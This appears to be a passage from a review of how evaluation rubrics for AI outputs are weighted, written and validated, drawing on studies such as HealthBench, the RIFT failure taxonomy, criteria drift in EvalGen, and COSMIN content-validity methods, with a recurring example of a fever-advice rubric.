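Changing the weights of a long test often makes little difference. In *IRT-Linked Standard Errors of Weighted Composites*, Childs, Elgie and colleagues (2004) reweighted two versions of a mathematics exam, one with 57 questions and the other with 44. They tried three sets of weights for the multiple-choice, short-answer and longer questions, including one that gave the longer questions 80% of the score. Correlations between the reweighted and original scores ranged from 0.97 to 1.00. They cite a 1970 review by Wang and Stanley, which explains that weights matter most when a score combines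 a few relatively independent parts. With many positively correlated items, even random weights give almost the same ranking.

The five-line fever rubric is clearly short enough for its weights to matter. For a rubric with 40 criteria, the finding is only partly reassuring. A high correlation means that most outputs keep roughly the same rank, but a safety rubric has to catch the occasional answer that does everything well except say when to go to hospital, and with 40 equally weighted criteria that answer scores 97.5%.

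Yang and colleagues tested how much weights matter in LLM judging by changing them while keeping the criteria and the judge's decisions fixed. Their method uses GPT-4.1 to choose the more important criterion in every pair for a given prompt. GPT-4.1 compares each pair in both orders, and the criteria count as equal if its answers conflict. The more important criterion should then get a fixed multiple of the other's weight. If urgent signs beat both headings and tone, headings and tone tie, and the multiple is three, the weights are 60%, 20% and 20%. When no set of weights fits every comparison, the method computes compromise weights and has GPT-4.1 reconsider its inconsistent choices.

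On six sets of paired answers with known preferences, scoring with equal weights identified the preferred answer in 58% to 81% of pairs, depending on the set. The new weights raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Asking GPT-4.1 to assign all the weights directly instead raised accuracy by at most 0.8 points and lowered it on two of the six sets. Yang and colleagues chose the multiple separately for each benchmark, which may slightly overstate the method's benefit, although accuracy changed little once the multiple was at least two.

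The effect was larger in some of their training runs. A small Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning with equal weights had a length-corrected win rate of 19.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness. With the new weights, its win rate was 23.5%. Two other models gained 2.7 and 3.8 points from the new weights.

These results show that weights deserve attention, but not that a language model should set them for medical advice. Yang and colleagues warn that the model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in fields such as healthcare. An author with a blueprint has already planned each part's share of the weight, and a few paediatricians could do the pairwise comparisons within a part in minutes.

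### Three measures of the weights

In their rubric study, Aich and colleagues offer three ways to check weights against a panel's content validity ratios (CVRs). They call a criterion "core" if its CVR is above 0, which requires more than half the panel's votes.

One measure is the rank correlation between the weights and the CVRs. It is 1 if criteria with more points always have more votes, and negative if they tend to have fewer. In the fever rubric, the correlation is about 0.63. Urgent signs and dosing have the most points and the most votes, which raises it, but headings come next in points and last in votes, which lowers it.

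Another measure is the core criteria's share of all points. The panel of ten's ratings gave urgent signs, dosing and fluids positive CVRs, so these core criteria carry 7/10 of the points, or 0.7.

The last is the score an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting everything else. When all weights are positive, it is

$$\text{score kept} = 1 - \frac{\text{smallest weight of any core criterion}}{\text{total weight}}$$

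The lowest-weighted core criterion in the fever rubric is fluids, at one point, so an answer can fail it and still score 0.9. Lower is better on this measure, but the 0.7 that an answer can score while failing urgent signs is more worrying. A long rubric will also do badly on this measure, however sensible it is, because an answer that fails one of 20 equally weighted core criteria can still score 0.95.

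The last two measures depend on how "core" is defined. Under Lawshe's stricter cut-off of nine votes out of ten, fluids would no longer count as core. The core share would fall to 0.6 and the score kept would improve to 0.7, even though the rubric stayed the same.

The score kept also shows a limit of adding up points. Failing one criterion can outweigh success on all the others only if that criterion carries more than half the total points, so at most one criterion can have this effect. An author who thinks that missing urgent signs or giving a dangerous dose should each be enough to fail an answer needs a separate rule, such as capping the score at 0.3 if the answer does either. The three measures don't cover such rules.

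### Nine faults, planted on purpose

Aich and colleagues tested whether measures like these detect real defects by damaging good rubrics in known ways. They started from their Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT), which lists nine ways a rubric can fail. The fever examples here are invented.

| Failure mode | What is wrong | Example in a fever rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | The wording has no fixed meaning | "Gives appropriate dosing advice" |
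| Ungrounded verification | The judge must check a fact with nothing to check it against | "The dose is correct", with no dosing table |
| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements | "Lists the urgent signs and gives a safe dose" |
| Missing criteria | No criterion covers a requirement | Nothing about urgent signs |
| Rigid | The criterion is stricter than the task | "Lists exactly five signs, numbered" |
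| Redundant | Two criteria reward the same thing | "Advises fluids" and "suggests drinks" |
| Hackable | Surface features earn the points | "Uses the word 'emergency' three times" |
| Misaligned | The criterion measures the wrong thing | "Recommends an antibiotic" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | The points don't match importance | Five points for headings, one for urgent signs |

The taxonomy treats subjective, ungrounded and bundled criteria as faults of reliability and the other six as faults of content validity.

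The experiment used 60 human-written rubrics. Half came from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as reports and reviews, and half from Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on technical tasks at the command line. For each of the first eight faults, the researchers damaged half the criteria in every rubric, which made 480 variants. They also damaged a quarter and three-quarters of the criteria in 15 of the rubrics, which added 240 variants, for a total of 720. A Claude Sonnet model did the rewriting, but simple deletions needed no model.

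GPT-5.5 then helped to calculate 17 signals for each clean and damaged rubric, including the average CVR, several measures of relevance, the number of criteria and a score for duplication. A simple statistical classifier was used to identify the fault from the change in all 17 signals between the clean rubric and its damaged version. On tasks that it hadn't seen in training, it was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused subjective language with ungrounded verification, or misaligned criteria with rigid ones. If each of those pairs counts as one fault, accuracy rises to 89.4%.

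For comparison, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to read the task and the rubric and name the fault directly. It was right 56.7% of the time. It called far too many rubrics misaligned, never identified ungrounded verification in 60 attempts, and recognized only 18% of clean rubrics as sound.

The test favored the classifier, which compared each damaged rubric with the clean original. Opus was given only one version and also had to decide whether anything was wrong at all. Three of the planted faults change the length of the rubric: deletion removed 7.3 criteria on average, duplication added 7.3, and merging removed 3.9. Counting the criteria in both versions could therefore reveal a lot. A developer with a new rubric has no clean original, and Aich and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosis would then require norms from many other rubrics.

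The failures of the direct approach may be the more useful finding, because many developers will simply ask a model to review their rubric. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, tried this with an earlier, eight-fault version of RIFT on HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 criteria written by physicians. Five model-based reviewers flagged between 11.4% and 29.6% of criteria as bundled, and between 1.6% and 41.9% of rubrics as hackable, depending on the reviewer. Pairs of reviewers had an average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the fault. The same models reached 0.74 to 0.88 when they decided whether an answer met a criterion.

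### What the signals missed

The average CVR fell sharply when the planted fault made criteria hackable, rigid or misaligned. Aich and colleagues report the changes as Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by the spread of the values. Researchers usually call 0.8 large, and these three were -2.83, -2.04 and -1.85. A second panel, with two Claude models and a Gemini model, found drops of similar size, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5. Reading criteria one at a time works well for detecting faults in the criteria themselves.

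Deleting a random half of the rubric's criteria barely changed the average CVR, because removing items at random from a list leaves its average about the same. In the fever rubric, the average CVR is 0.36. Deleting the urgent signs criterion lowers it to 0.20 and deleting the headings criterion raises it to 0.55, but the average over all five possible single deletions is still 0.36. Apart from the counts of criteria, the only signal that reliably changed was representativeness, which compares the rubric's points with the importance of the task's objectives. It fell by a modest 0.38.

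Merging criteria made rubrics look better by raising their weighted relevance by 1.50, and merging more criteria raised it further. This measure adds up the importance of the objectives each criterion serves, then averages those sums across the criteria. Using the fever blueprint's shares, urgent signs get 0.4, dosing and fluids 0.3 each, and headings and tone 0.1 each, for a total of 1.2 and an average of 0.24. If urgent signs and dosing are merged into one criterion, it gets 0.7. The total is still 1.2, but there are now four criteria, so the average rises to 0.30.

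The merged rubric is worse because an answer with the right signs and a dangerous dose can no longer earn credit for the signs and lose points only for the dose. Rewarding a model for writing rubrics with high average relevance would teach it to merge criteria. Aich and colleagues recommend reporting the number of criteria beside the average, which makes merging easier to spot.

Bundling also changes real scores. Dixit and Hosseini split bundled criteria in the HealthBench Professional rubrics into equal parts and had the same judge score the same answers again. Splitting criteria that asked for "at least one of the following" lowered scores in the affected conversations by 8.2 to 15.9 points, while splitting those that asked for "all of the following" raised them by 18.9 points. Over the whole benchmark, the effects partly cancelled out. When a single judge scored six models, their average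 scores fell by about one to three points and their ranking didn't change.

Splitting an "at least one" criterion into separate criteria doesn't always improve a rubric. It helps with danger signs, because a parent needs to know all of them and an answer that lists one of three shouldn't get full credit. But an answer that names one suitable fever medicine may be as good as an answer that names two, so for medicines a paediatrician would mean "at least one".

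Wrong weights were the planted fault that most signals missed. A separate test of this fault used 105 variants of 35 rubrics, made by moving points from core criteria to the other criteria without changing the wording. Only one of the 17 signals, representativeness, changed, because only its formula includes the weights. The three separate weight measures responded strongly.

| Points the researchers set out to move | Rank correlation with CVR | Share of points on core criteria | Score kept after one core failure |
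|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.956 |
| 25% | -0.52 | 0.47 | 0.974 |
| 50% | -0.56 | 0.25 | 0.988 |
| 75% | -0.56 | 0.08 | 0.996 |

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the same panel votes were used to choose which criteria would lose points and to measure the effect. Moving 25% of all points off core criteria has to lower the core share by 0.25, and it fell from 0.72 to 0.47. The table confirms that the formulas work as intended, but not that the panel correctly identified the core criteria.

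### Whether ten expert rubrics are backwards

Aich and colleagues also applied the weight measures to the 60 original rubrics. In 12 of them every criterion had the same CVR, so there was no order to compare. Ten of the other 48, about a fifth, had a negative rank correlation. They conclude that these ten expert rubrics weight their criteria backwards, which would mean that the rubrics reward the wrong things.

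But the "panel" was GPT-5.5 playing five personas it had invented from the task's instruction. A negative correlation therefore shows that a human author disagreed with a language model about what matters. The author may have known something that isn't in the instruction. In one of the GDPval tasks, for example, a paramedic reviews emergency heart care, and an experienced paramedic might give many points to a detail that looks minor to an outsider. The author may also have been careless, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

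The votes are also noisy. A criterion is core if it gets at least three of five votes, which would happen half the time if the votes were coin tosses. Core criteria carried 83.5% of the points in the human rubrics on average, so the votes weren't random, but one changed vote can still make a core criterion inessential.

The ten rubrics with negative correlations may be no different from the rest, because chance alone could produce that many. The average correlation over the 48 rubrics was weak, at 0.195. Deleting half the criteria removed 7.3 on average, so a typical rubric had about 15. With 15 criteria, a rank correlation has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√14, or 0.27, from chance alone. Even if every author agreed with the panel to the same weak degree, about 11 of the 48 correlations would be negative.

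The weak average is harder to dismiss. Either human authors often set weights without much thought, or GPT-5.5 is a poor judge of what matters in these jobs, or quite possibly both. Practitioners could settle which by ranking the criteria of a few dozen rubrics in their own fields without seeing the points.

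## Criteria written by experts, developers and language models

Criteria written by different people or models cover different requirements, and later checks may not add the missing ones. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written by experts, lay users and language models for nutrition and maths teaching. The experts were five dietitians and five maths teachers. The ten lay users had previously had help from a nutrition professional or a tutor. The language models, all from 2024, were two GPT-4 models, two Claude models and one Gemini model.

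Each field had three requests. In nutrition, one person asked whether a sugary cereal was a good breakfast for managing blood sugar, a woman with Crohn's disease asked what to eat, and a man asked about diets for losing weight. In maths, students asked for a hint on an equation, feedback on a worked solution and help with the quadratic formula. The authors first wrote criteria after reading only the request. They then read three chatbot answers to it and added or revised criteria. Here are some of the results, in shortened form:

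| Request | Expert | Lay user | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugary cereal | Recommends cereals with under 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein | Lists every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assesses the effect of the cereal's added sugar |
| Losing weight | Leaves out specific diets such as ketogenic or intermittent fasting | Gives examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods | Advises against harmful or unsustainable diets |
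| Hint on an equation | Offers another approach, such as finding a common denominator | Walks through the solution from the start and shows where the student is | Guides the student without solving the whole problem |
| Quadratic formula | Includes the standard form, ax² + bx + c | Begins with a short introduction to quadratic equations | States the formula correctly |

The experts drew on professional standards, and the dietitians also worked out acceptable calorie deficits and the weight loss to expect from them. Lay users asked for practical things like food within their budget, plain language and bullet points. The models mostly restated the request. For example, one model required "clear, actionable dietary advice" tailored to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease, which is what she had asked for.

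A vague criterion depends on the judge's own expertise. "Advises against harmful diets" works only if the judge can identify which diets are harmful for this man, while the dietitian's version lists two. But a list can be too short. The dietitian added the paleo diet and carb cycling after reading an answer that recommended them, and another chatbot may recommend a harmful diet that isn't listed.

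Experts can also write a precise criterion about the wrong mistake. In the feedback task, two cars leave cities 120 miles apart and drive towards each other at 40 and 60 miles per hour. The student wrote 40t = 60t and got t = 2/3. One teacher's criterion required the answer to tell the student that they should have subtracted instead of dividing. But subtracting gives t = 0, because the equation is wrong. The two distances should add up to 120 miles, so the cars meet after 1.2 hours. The teacher may have covered the equation in another criterion, but an answer could meet this one without correcting the student's main mistake.

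### What each group left out

Szymanski and colleagues report the average number of criteria per author for each topic, and the totals below are the sums of those averages. The number before each slash is for criteria that authors wrote before seeing any answers, and the number after it is for those they added or revised afterwards.

| Topic in nutrition | Dietitians | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
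| Diet safety | 1.2 / 2.0 | 0 / 0 | 1.2 / 0.2 |
| Follow-up questions | 2.6 / 0.6 | 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Understandable wording | 0 / 4.2 | 0.6 / 1.8 | 1.2 / 0.4 |
| Visual layout | 0 / 1.4 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| All topics | 22.4 / 25.6 | 19.2 / 14.0 | 27.2 / 23.4 |

In maths, the totals in the first and second phases were 14.4 and 17.4 for teachers, 13.4 and 14.4 for lay users, and 25.8 and 17.6 for models. Szymanski and colleagues describe the counts in the two phases as similar, which is a slight overstatement because the models' count fell by almost a third.

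The models wrote the most criteria before seeing any answers, but none of their nutrition criteria required the chatbot to ask the user a question. The dietitians thought of this at once. Even a long fever rubric from these models could easily omit the criterion about missing facts. Lay users wrote nothing about diet safety in either phase, so a rubric from them alone would have a more serious gap.

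Experts focus on facts and lay users on presentation mainly before they have read any answers. The dietitians began with no criteria about wording, but after reading answers they wrote more than twice as many such criteria as the lay users did.

Five authors per group in each field is a small sample, so a single dietitian could account for many of the criteria on wording. The comparison also favoured the human authors. They spent about 25 minutes on each request, with an interviewer who asked what information an answer should include. The models got a short instruction to write one-sentence statements that a judge could mark true or false. Szymanski and colleagues kept the prompts minimal to measure baseline behaviour. A newer model with better instructions and the relevant documents can write much more specific criteria, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for the due-diligence tasks.

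### Criteria that models devise for themselves

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested models' own criteria on a wider range of tasks. Its framework, GER-Eval, gives a model a task description and asks for criteria with names, definitions and scales. The study used five models, again from the 2024 generation, and four datasets that people had already rated: chatbot dialogue, responses to instructions, news summaries and summaries of biomedical papers. The models wrote five to eight criteria for each dataset.

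When the models saw only the task description, an average of 78% of their distinct criteria matched something in the human rubric. The average was 70% when they also saw sample inputs, and 77% when they saw pairs of good and bad outputs as well. The examples therefore changed the models' criteria but did not bring them closer to the human rubrics overall.

These percentages measure precision, so they don't show which criteria the models left out. The human rubric for news summaries has four criteria: coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A model that wrote criteria only for coherence and fluency would score 100%, even though neither criterion checks the summary against the article.

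A low percentage can be misleading too. The experts rated the biomedical summaries on readability, coherence, redundancy and informativeness. GPT-4o's list for the same task includes accuracy and use of terminology, neither of which has an obvious match in the human rubric. But a summary that misreports a medical finding is worse than a repetitive one. GPT-4o also listed engagement, which is harder to justify for a summary of a scientific paper.

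Criteria also differ between models. For chatbot dialogue, the criteria from GPT-4o and Llama both included coherence, relevance and engagement. Only GPT-4o's included humour, creativity, politeness and depth, and only Llama's included fluency and contextual understanding. A developer who generates a rubric with one model may not notice that another would have produced different criteria.

### Criteria drift

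The dietitians' late interest in wording is an example of criteria drift. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) described criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* after watching nine developers use EvalGen. EvalGen suggests criteria and then looks for automatic checks that agree with the user's grades. The developers were evaluating a model that identified up to three well-known people or things in each tweet and described them.

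Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For instance, two of them had required every item the model extracted to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns.

Reading outputs also showed developers that they hadn't decided what a criterion meant. All nine wanted to keep hashtags out of the results. But if a tweet contained "#Nike", one developer wanted no mention of Nike, while another wanted the name without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check for the hash character, which suited only the second. Another developer gave some outputs bad grades to stay consistent with earlier grades, though they no longer thought the outputs were bad.

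Shankar and colleagues call this a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to work out their criteria. Criteria written in advance miss failures that nobody imagined, such as a chatbot recommending carb cycling, while those written afterwards tend to fit whatever outputs the rubric's author happened to read.

Reading only a small sample of answers makes the second problem worse. If 5% of answers have a certain fault, an author who reads three has only a 14% chance of seeing it. One of the nine developers thought the tool should enforce reading 20 answers, which would raise the chance to 64%. Reaching 95% takes about 60 answers.

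Authors may also turn features of the outputs into requirements. In the nutrition study, one answer opened by stating whether the cereal was a good choice, and a dietitian then wrote a criterion requiring answers to do this right away. That requirement is probably a good one. In maths, a model required the answer to give multiplying both sides by 4 as the next step, because one of the answers did so. A correct hint that suggested a different step would fail this criterion, although one of the teachers had asked for alternative approaches.

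Criteria based on the same outputs sometimes conflicted. A teacher's criterion required hints to stop after one step, while a model's required a breakdown of the next steps. The student had asked for hints without the answer, so the teacher's criterion seems closer to the request.

Criteria may never stop changing. The developers had at most 40 minutes with EvalGen, and they might have settled on fixed criteria with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the developers were adapting their criteria to the model's behaviour, and a new model will behave differently. They compare this to a court of law, where new cases keep changing how judges understand a standard.

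Szymanski and colleagues recommend writing criteria in stages. Experts write criteria before they see any outputs and, if the budget allows, return later to look for errors and omissions. Lay users contribute during usability testing, and models write basic checks from the prompt alone. Nobody has yet tested this workflow. For a safety rubric, the experts' second review shouldn't be optional, because the dietitians wrote more criteria about diet safety after reading the answers than before.

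A blueprint can help an author decide what to do with a late criterion. Suppose the fever rubric's author reads an answer that recommends an ice bath. A criterion against ice baths belongs under safe treatment, so the author should add the missing criterion. If a late criterion fits no part of the blueprint, adding it changes the construct, and the author should say so.

Loosening a criterion needs more caution. If every chatbot gives doses in milligrams per kilogram, an author who reads enough of their answers may stop seeing this as a fault, but a parent with no scales to weigh the child still can't work out the dose. Testing the revised criteria on a model whose outputs the author hasn't read would show whether they work more generally.

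### Physicians writing at scale

Large benchmarks divide the writing among many experts. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its Chinese medical benchmark with HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. The median conversation has 11 criteria. Language models generated most of the conversations, so the rubrics cover real patients' needs only as well as those conversations do.

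According to *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), each HealthBench conversation belongs to one of seven themes, such as emergency referrals or seeking context. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. A criterion is worth between -10 and +10 points.

In one of their examples, a clinician has a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. An answer earns 10 points for telling the clinician in the first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for specific dosing of the clotting factor. It loses 10 points if it fails to direct the clinician to emergency help. An answer that gets the fluids and dosing right but never mentions calling for help scores (7 + 8 - 10) / 25, or 0.2. An answer that only says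 to call for help scores 0.4. Rewarding the call for help and also penalizing its absence gives the most urgent step a suitably large effect on the score.

Much of the published evidence about HealthBench's rubrics concerns how often graders agree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on whether answers met 34 "consensus" criteria, which recur across conversations. Usually two physicians judged each pairing of an answer with a criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these pairings. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's automatic judge, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another.

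Disagreement was highest on seeking context, at 30.0%, and next highest on emergency referrals, at 25.8%. These topics also matter most in the fever rubric, so removing the contested criteria would make the rubric less safe. Rewording the criteria might not help much, because differences between criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians were much more likely to disagree when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Better prompts might therefore improve agreement more than better criteria would.

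None of this shows whether the criteria cover what a good health answer needs. The 34 consensus criteria have some evidence of content validity, because physicians agreed on them, and 3,671 of the conversations include at least one. For the tens of thousands of other criteria, the main published evidence is that physicians wrote them. The themes and axes list parts of the construct, but a blueprint would also justify each part's share of the points. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing medical benchmark, argues that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one above another or any formal link to medical evidence.

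*GAPS* instead generates its criteria from clinical guidelines. This makes each criterion easy to trace, and a physician can check whether the guideline supports it. But guidelines also have gaps, and are unlikely to cover families without scales.

Zheng and colleagues give a fuller account of how physicians reviewed their rubrics. Each of the benchmark's 2,500 cases has 30 criteria, because most cases in a pilot needed between 28 and 32. Rubric writers could consult a bank of 73 general criteria, and a second physician reviewed every case, though some reviews were much more thorough than others. Senior clinicians then audited about a fifth of the cases that remained after screening, checking among other things whether the criteria were correct, necessary and consistent with guidelines. The check for necessity is close to Lawshe's question of whether an item is essential, although the paper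 doesn't report the votes.

Physicians wrote both this benchmark and HealthBench, yet one has almost three times as many criteria per case. The cases differ, so neither number is necessarily wrong, but expertise alone evidently doesn't determine how much a rubric should include.

Another result raises doubts about the longer rubrics. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the Chinese cases, and a separate group of physicians scored them. The answers met only 34% of the criteria, or about ten out of 30. If a practising physician can give an acceptable answer that meets a third of the criteria, many of the remaining criteria may not be essential. It is also possible that busy doctors leave out things that patients need.

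The way Zheng and colleagues selected cases could have contributed to this. They excluded cases on which answers from three strong models scored above 50%. This filter keeps difficult cases, as intended, but it also tends to keep cases with faulty criteria that good answers don't meet. The later audit would have caught some of these, but it covered only a fifth of the cases.

### Developers as authors

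Physicians' time is expensive, and Zheng and colleagues estimate that writing each case takes 8 to 16 hours, depending on its difficulty. That comes to about 30,000 hours for the whole benchmark, before any review. Few companies would spend that much on testing one product, so developers often write the criteria themselves.

Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a three-person team at a US university for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team drafted criteria from online guides to good practice but found the result too generic. The project manager guessed that the team's own criteria would rate six out of ten and that experts could raise this to about nine.

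The team then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts. The experts edited the draft, compared the chatbot's outputs with an LLM judge's ratings, and tried the chatbot themselves. They made the criteria more descriptive and refined the scales but left the structure largely unchanged. The draft may have been sound, or the experts may not have noticed what it lacked. The experts also couldn't see how an edit would change the judge's ratings, which discouraged bigger changes.

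Several experts found the task confusing. They kept thinking about what they wanted from the chatbot instead of whether the criteria captured it. One had trouble remembering that the judge was evaluating the chatbot while the experts were evaluating the criteria. Another wanted to see the criteria in advance, to have time to connect them with real consultations. These problems seem easy to fix, for example by first asking experts to criticize some outputs and then turning their complaints into criteria.

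Experts also grew tired, though mostly from other work. To collect example conversations, the team had 18 experts type advice to a simulated lecturer, and one expert could manage only two or three conversations at a time because the problems repeated. Rating whole conversations against the criteria was so tedious that the developers took over. They believed the workshops had taught them how the experts would apply the criteria. Having both groups rate the same few dozen conversations would test that belief with little extra work.

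The developers also used scores to decide which criteria mattered. If most outputs got perfect scores on a criterion, the technical lead thought it might be unimportant and tried another that might separate their model from a standard GPT model. This reasoning confuses a low effective weight with a lack of relevance. The study covered one team at one university, and the lead researcher belonged to it, so other developers may work quite differently.

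Few studies directly compare developers' rubrics with anyone else's. The nutrition and maths study had no developers among its authors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies and classified them by clinical task, judge, technique and validation, but not by who wrote the rubric.

Shankar and colleagues made the closest comparison when they acted as the developers in a test of EvalGen. The program being evaluated extracted details such as symptoms and medicines from transcripts of doctor-patient calls. The researchers chose three criteria: a word limit, the presence of six required fields and the absence of personal information. SPADE, a fully automatic system, produced five checks for the same program, including one for neutral tone, which the researchers hadn't thought necessary. Each set caught only a third of the bad outputs. None of the researchers'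 three criteria required the symptoms and medicines to match what the patient had said.

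## Criteria written with the people affected

A patient on one of those calls would probably have noticed that gap at once. Health researchers rely on what patients know when they write patient-reported outcome measures, questionnaires that patients fill in about their own pain, tiredness or daily life. Only the patient feels the symptom, so a doctor writing alone has to guess which parts of it matter. A doctor's questionnaire on fatigue might ask about sleep and climbing stairs but not about following a conversation in the evening. Patients who mainly struggle with conversation would look healthier than they are, even if they answered honestly.

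*COSMIN methodology for evaluating the content validity of patient-reported outcome measures* (Terwee, Prinsen and colleagues, 2018) sets out how to check for such faults. COSMIN is an international initiative that develops standards for choosing health measures. Its team surveyed 159 experts from 21 countries over four rounds and adopted a proposal if at least 67% of respondents agreed. This produced ten criteria, grouped into three tests.

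| Test | What it asks | Criteria | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the questions suit the construct, the patients and the intended use? | 5 | Patients and professionals |
| Comprehensiveness | Does the questionnaire include every key concept? | 1 | Patients and professionals |
| Comprehensibility | Do patients understand the questions as the author meant them? | 4 | Patients, while reviewers check the wording |

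Relevance and comprehensiveness are close to Messick's relevance and representativeness. The bigger change is who judges them. The COSMIN team replaced "experts" with "professionals" when referring to doctors and researchers, because it considers patients the primary experts. It also dropped a proposal to ask professionals whether a questionnaire is comprehensible, since a doctor can't know how a patient will read a question.

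COSMIN rates a study's quality by the lowest mark it earned on any standard, so excellent interviews can't compensate for a sample of the wrong patients. Most rubrics use a compensatory formula instead, so points for headings can offset points lost for missing danger signs.

### Interviews before and after the draft

Researchers usually talk to patients twice. The first time, before writing any questions, they hold concept-elicitation interviews, in which patients describe the condition in their own words. The researchers then sort these descriptions into concepts and write questions about them. For COSMIN's top rating, at least two researchers must independently code half or more of the material, so that the result doesn't depend on one person's interpretation.

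Once there is a draft, patients take part in cognitive interviews, in which they read each question, explain what it means and describe how they arrived at an answer. A survey can test relevance and comprehensiveness if patients rate every question separately, but COSMIN rates a survey alone as "doubtful" evidence of comprehensibility. People who misunderstand a question often don't know it, so they can't report the problem in a survey.

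For the fever rubric, concept elicitation might mean asking parents to describe the last night their child had a fever. One parent might mention guessing the child's weight, and another a bottle with no syringe. Neither would probably suggest "usable without scales" if asked directly for criteria.

When patients are asked what a questionnaire is missing, they nearly always suggest something. Terwee and colleagues point out that some suggestions repeat a concept the questionnaire already covers or belong to a different construct. A parent may reasonably want the chatbot to remember the child's name, but that has little to do with safety. The rubric's author still has to compare each suggestion with the blueprint.

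Rubrics differ from these questionnaires because the judge fills them in, rather than the people affected. Parents can test the fever rubric's relevance and comprehensiveness, but its comprehensibility depends on whether the judge reads each criterion as the parents meant it. *Content validity of mobility measures in arthrogryposis multiplex congenita*, a study of a condition that stiffens joints from birth, has already applied COSMIN's principles, with only minor changes, to measures that clinicians rather than patients fill in.

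### What the US regulator asks for

Drug companies use these measures as evidence that a treatment helps people, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a strong interest in their content. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), recommends that patients or caregivers collaborate with clinical experts in developing a new measure. The people consulted should resemble the target patients in their illness and demographics. Developers should also record the history of every question, including how it changed, and show that the measure captures all the important parts of the concept.

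The FDA considers patients' input especially important when the concept is close to their daily experience of the disease. This rule is also useful for dividing up the work on a rubric. In the fever blueprint, parents should have most of the say on practical use by the family, which is very close to their experience. Paediatricians and pharmacists should decide the maximum safe dose, which is further from it.

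The FDA also discourages proxy reports, in which someone else answers as if they were the patient. If a child is too young to describe an itch, the parent should report how much the child scratches, not how itchy the child feels. Asking a language model to answer as a parent is also a weak kind of proxy report, because the model has no particular parent to observe.

### Six objects and three communities

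Johnson and colleagues tried something similar with rubrics for AI-generated images. They wanted to measure "cultural appropriateness", roughly whether a picture of an object respects the knowledge and values of the people the object belongs to, and they let those people decide the details. Ten participants were blind or had low vision and lived in the UK, nine came from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala.

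The UK participants discussed a guide cane and a braille notetaker (an electronic device for reading and writing braille). Those from Tamil Nadu discussed the pallanguzhi (a board game) and the mridangam (a drum). Those from Kerala discussed the kasavu saree and the chundan vallam (a long racing boat).

In the workshops, participants saw 10 images of each assistive device or 16 of each Indian object, and explained why the public should or shouldn't see each one. They then listed the features that mattered most. Blind participants heard descriptions written to a template by a blind member of the research team, and most brought a sighted friend or relative who could tell them more about the images.

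The researchers separated the visible features participants mentioned from their reasons for mentioning them. They turned the features into 5 to 10 yes-or-no criteria per object and used the reasons as headings. Participants in all three groups cared about whether the object could do its job and whether it could be mistaken for something else. A wooden walking stick failed as a guide cane on both counts because it is a different mobility aid that mostly sighted people use.

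An image passes only if it meets every criterion. This rule was stricter than the workshop participants. The published rates imply that a majority of participants accepted 24 of the 84 images, while only 15 passed the rubrics. Part of the difference comes from counting an Indian participant's "needs improvement" as acceptance.

The rubrics and the majority agreed on about 85% of the images, but a rubric that rejected every image would have agreed on 71%. The drum rubric did reject all 16 of its images. The participants' reactions to these images had also shaped the criteria, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, so a proper test would need new images and new participants.

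### What GPT-4o got wrong

For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write a rubric for each object. The first author then annotated these rubrics with team members from the communities.

| Object | GPT-4o's rubric | What community members said |
|---|---|---|
| Braille notetaker | Requires a screen or other display for visual feedback | A visual display is no use to a blind person, and many notetakers have none |
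| Guide cane | Requires a red band near the bottom | Red tape often means that the user is deaf-blind, so it shouldn't be a requirement |
| Mridangam | Omits the black circular membrane on the drumheads | The membrane helps give the drum its tone |
| Pallanguzhi | Requires seven pits in each row | The number can vary from five to seven |
| Kasavu saree | Accepts cotton or silk | It must be cotton |
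| Chundan vallam | Mentions oars but not how the crew uses them | Each rower has one paddle and faces the stern |

The saree rubric was otherwise much like the community's, with criteria for the same off-white cloth and gold border. The notetaker rubric was the worst because its display criterion would penalize an accurate picture of a device made for blind people and reward one that added a screen.

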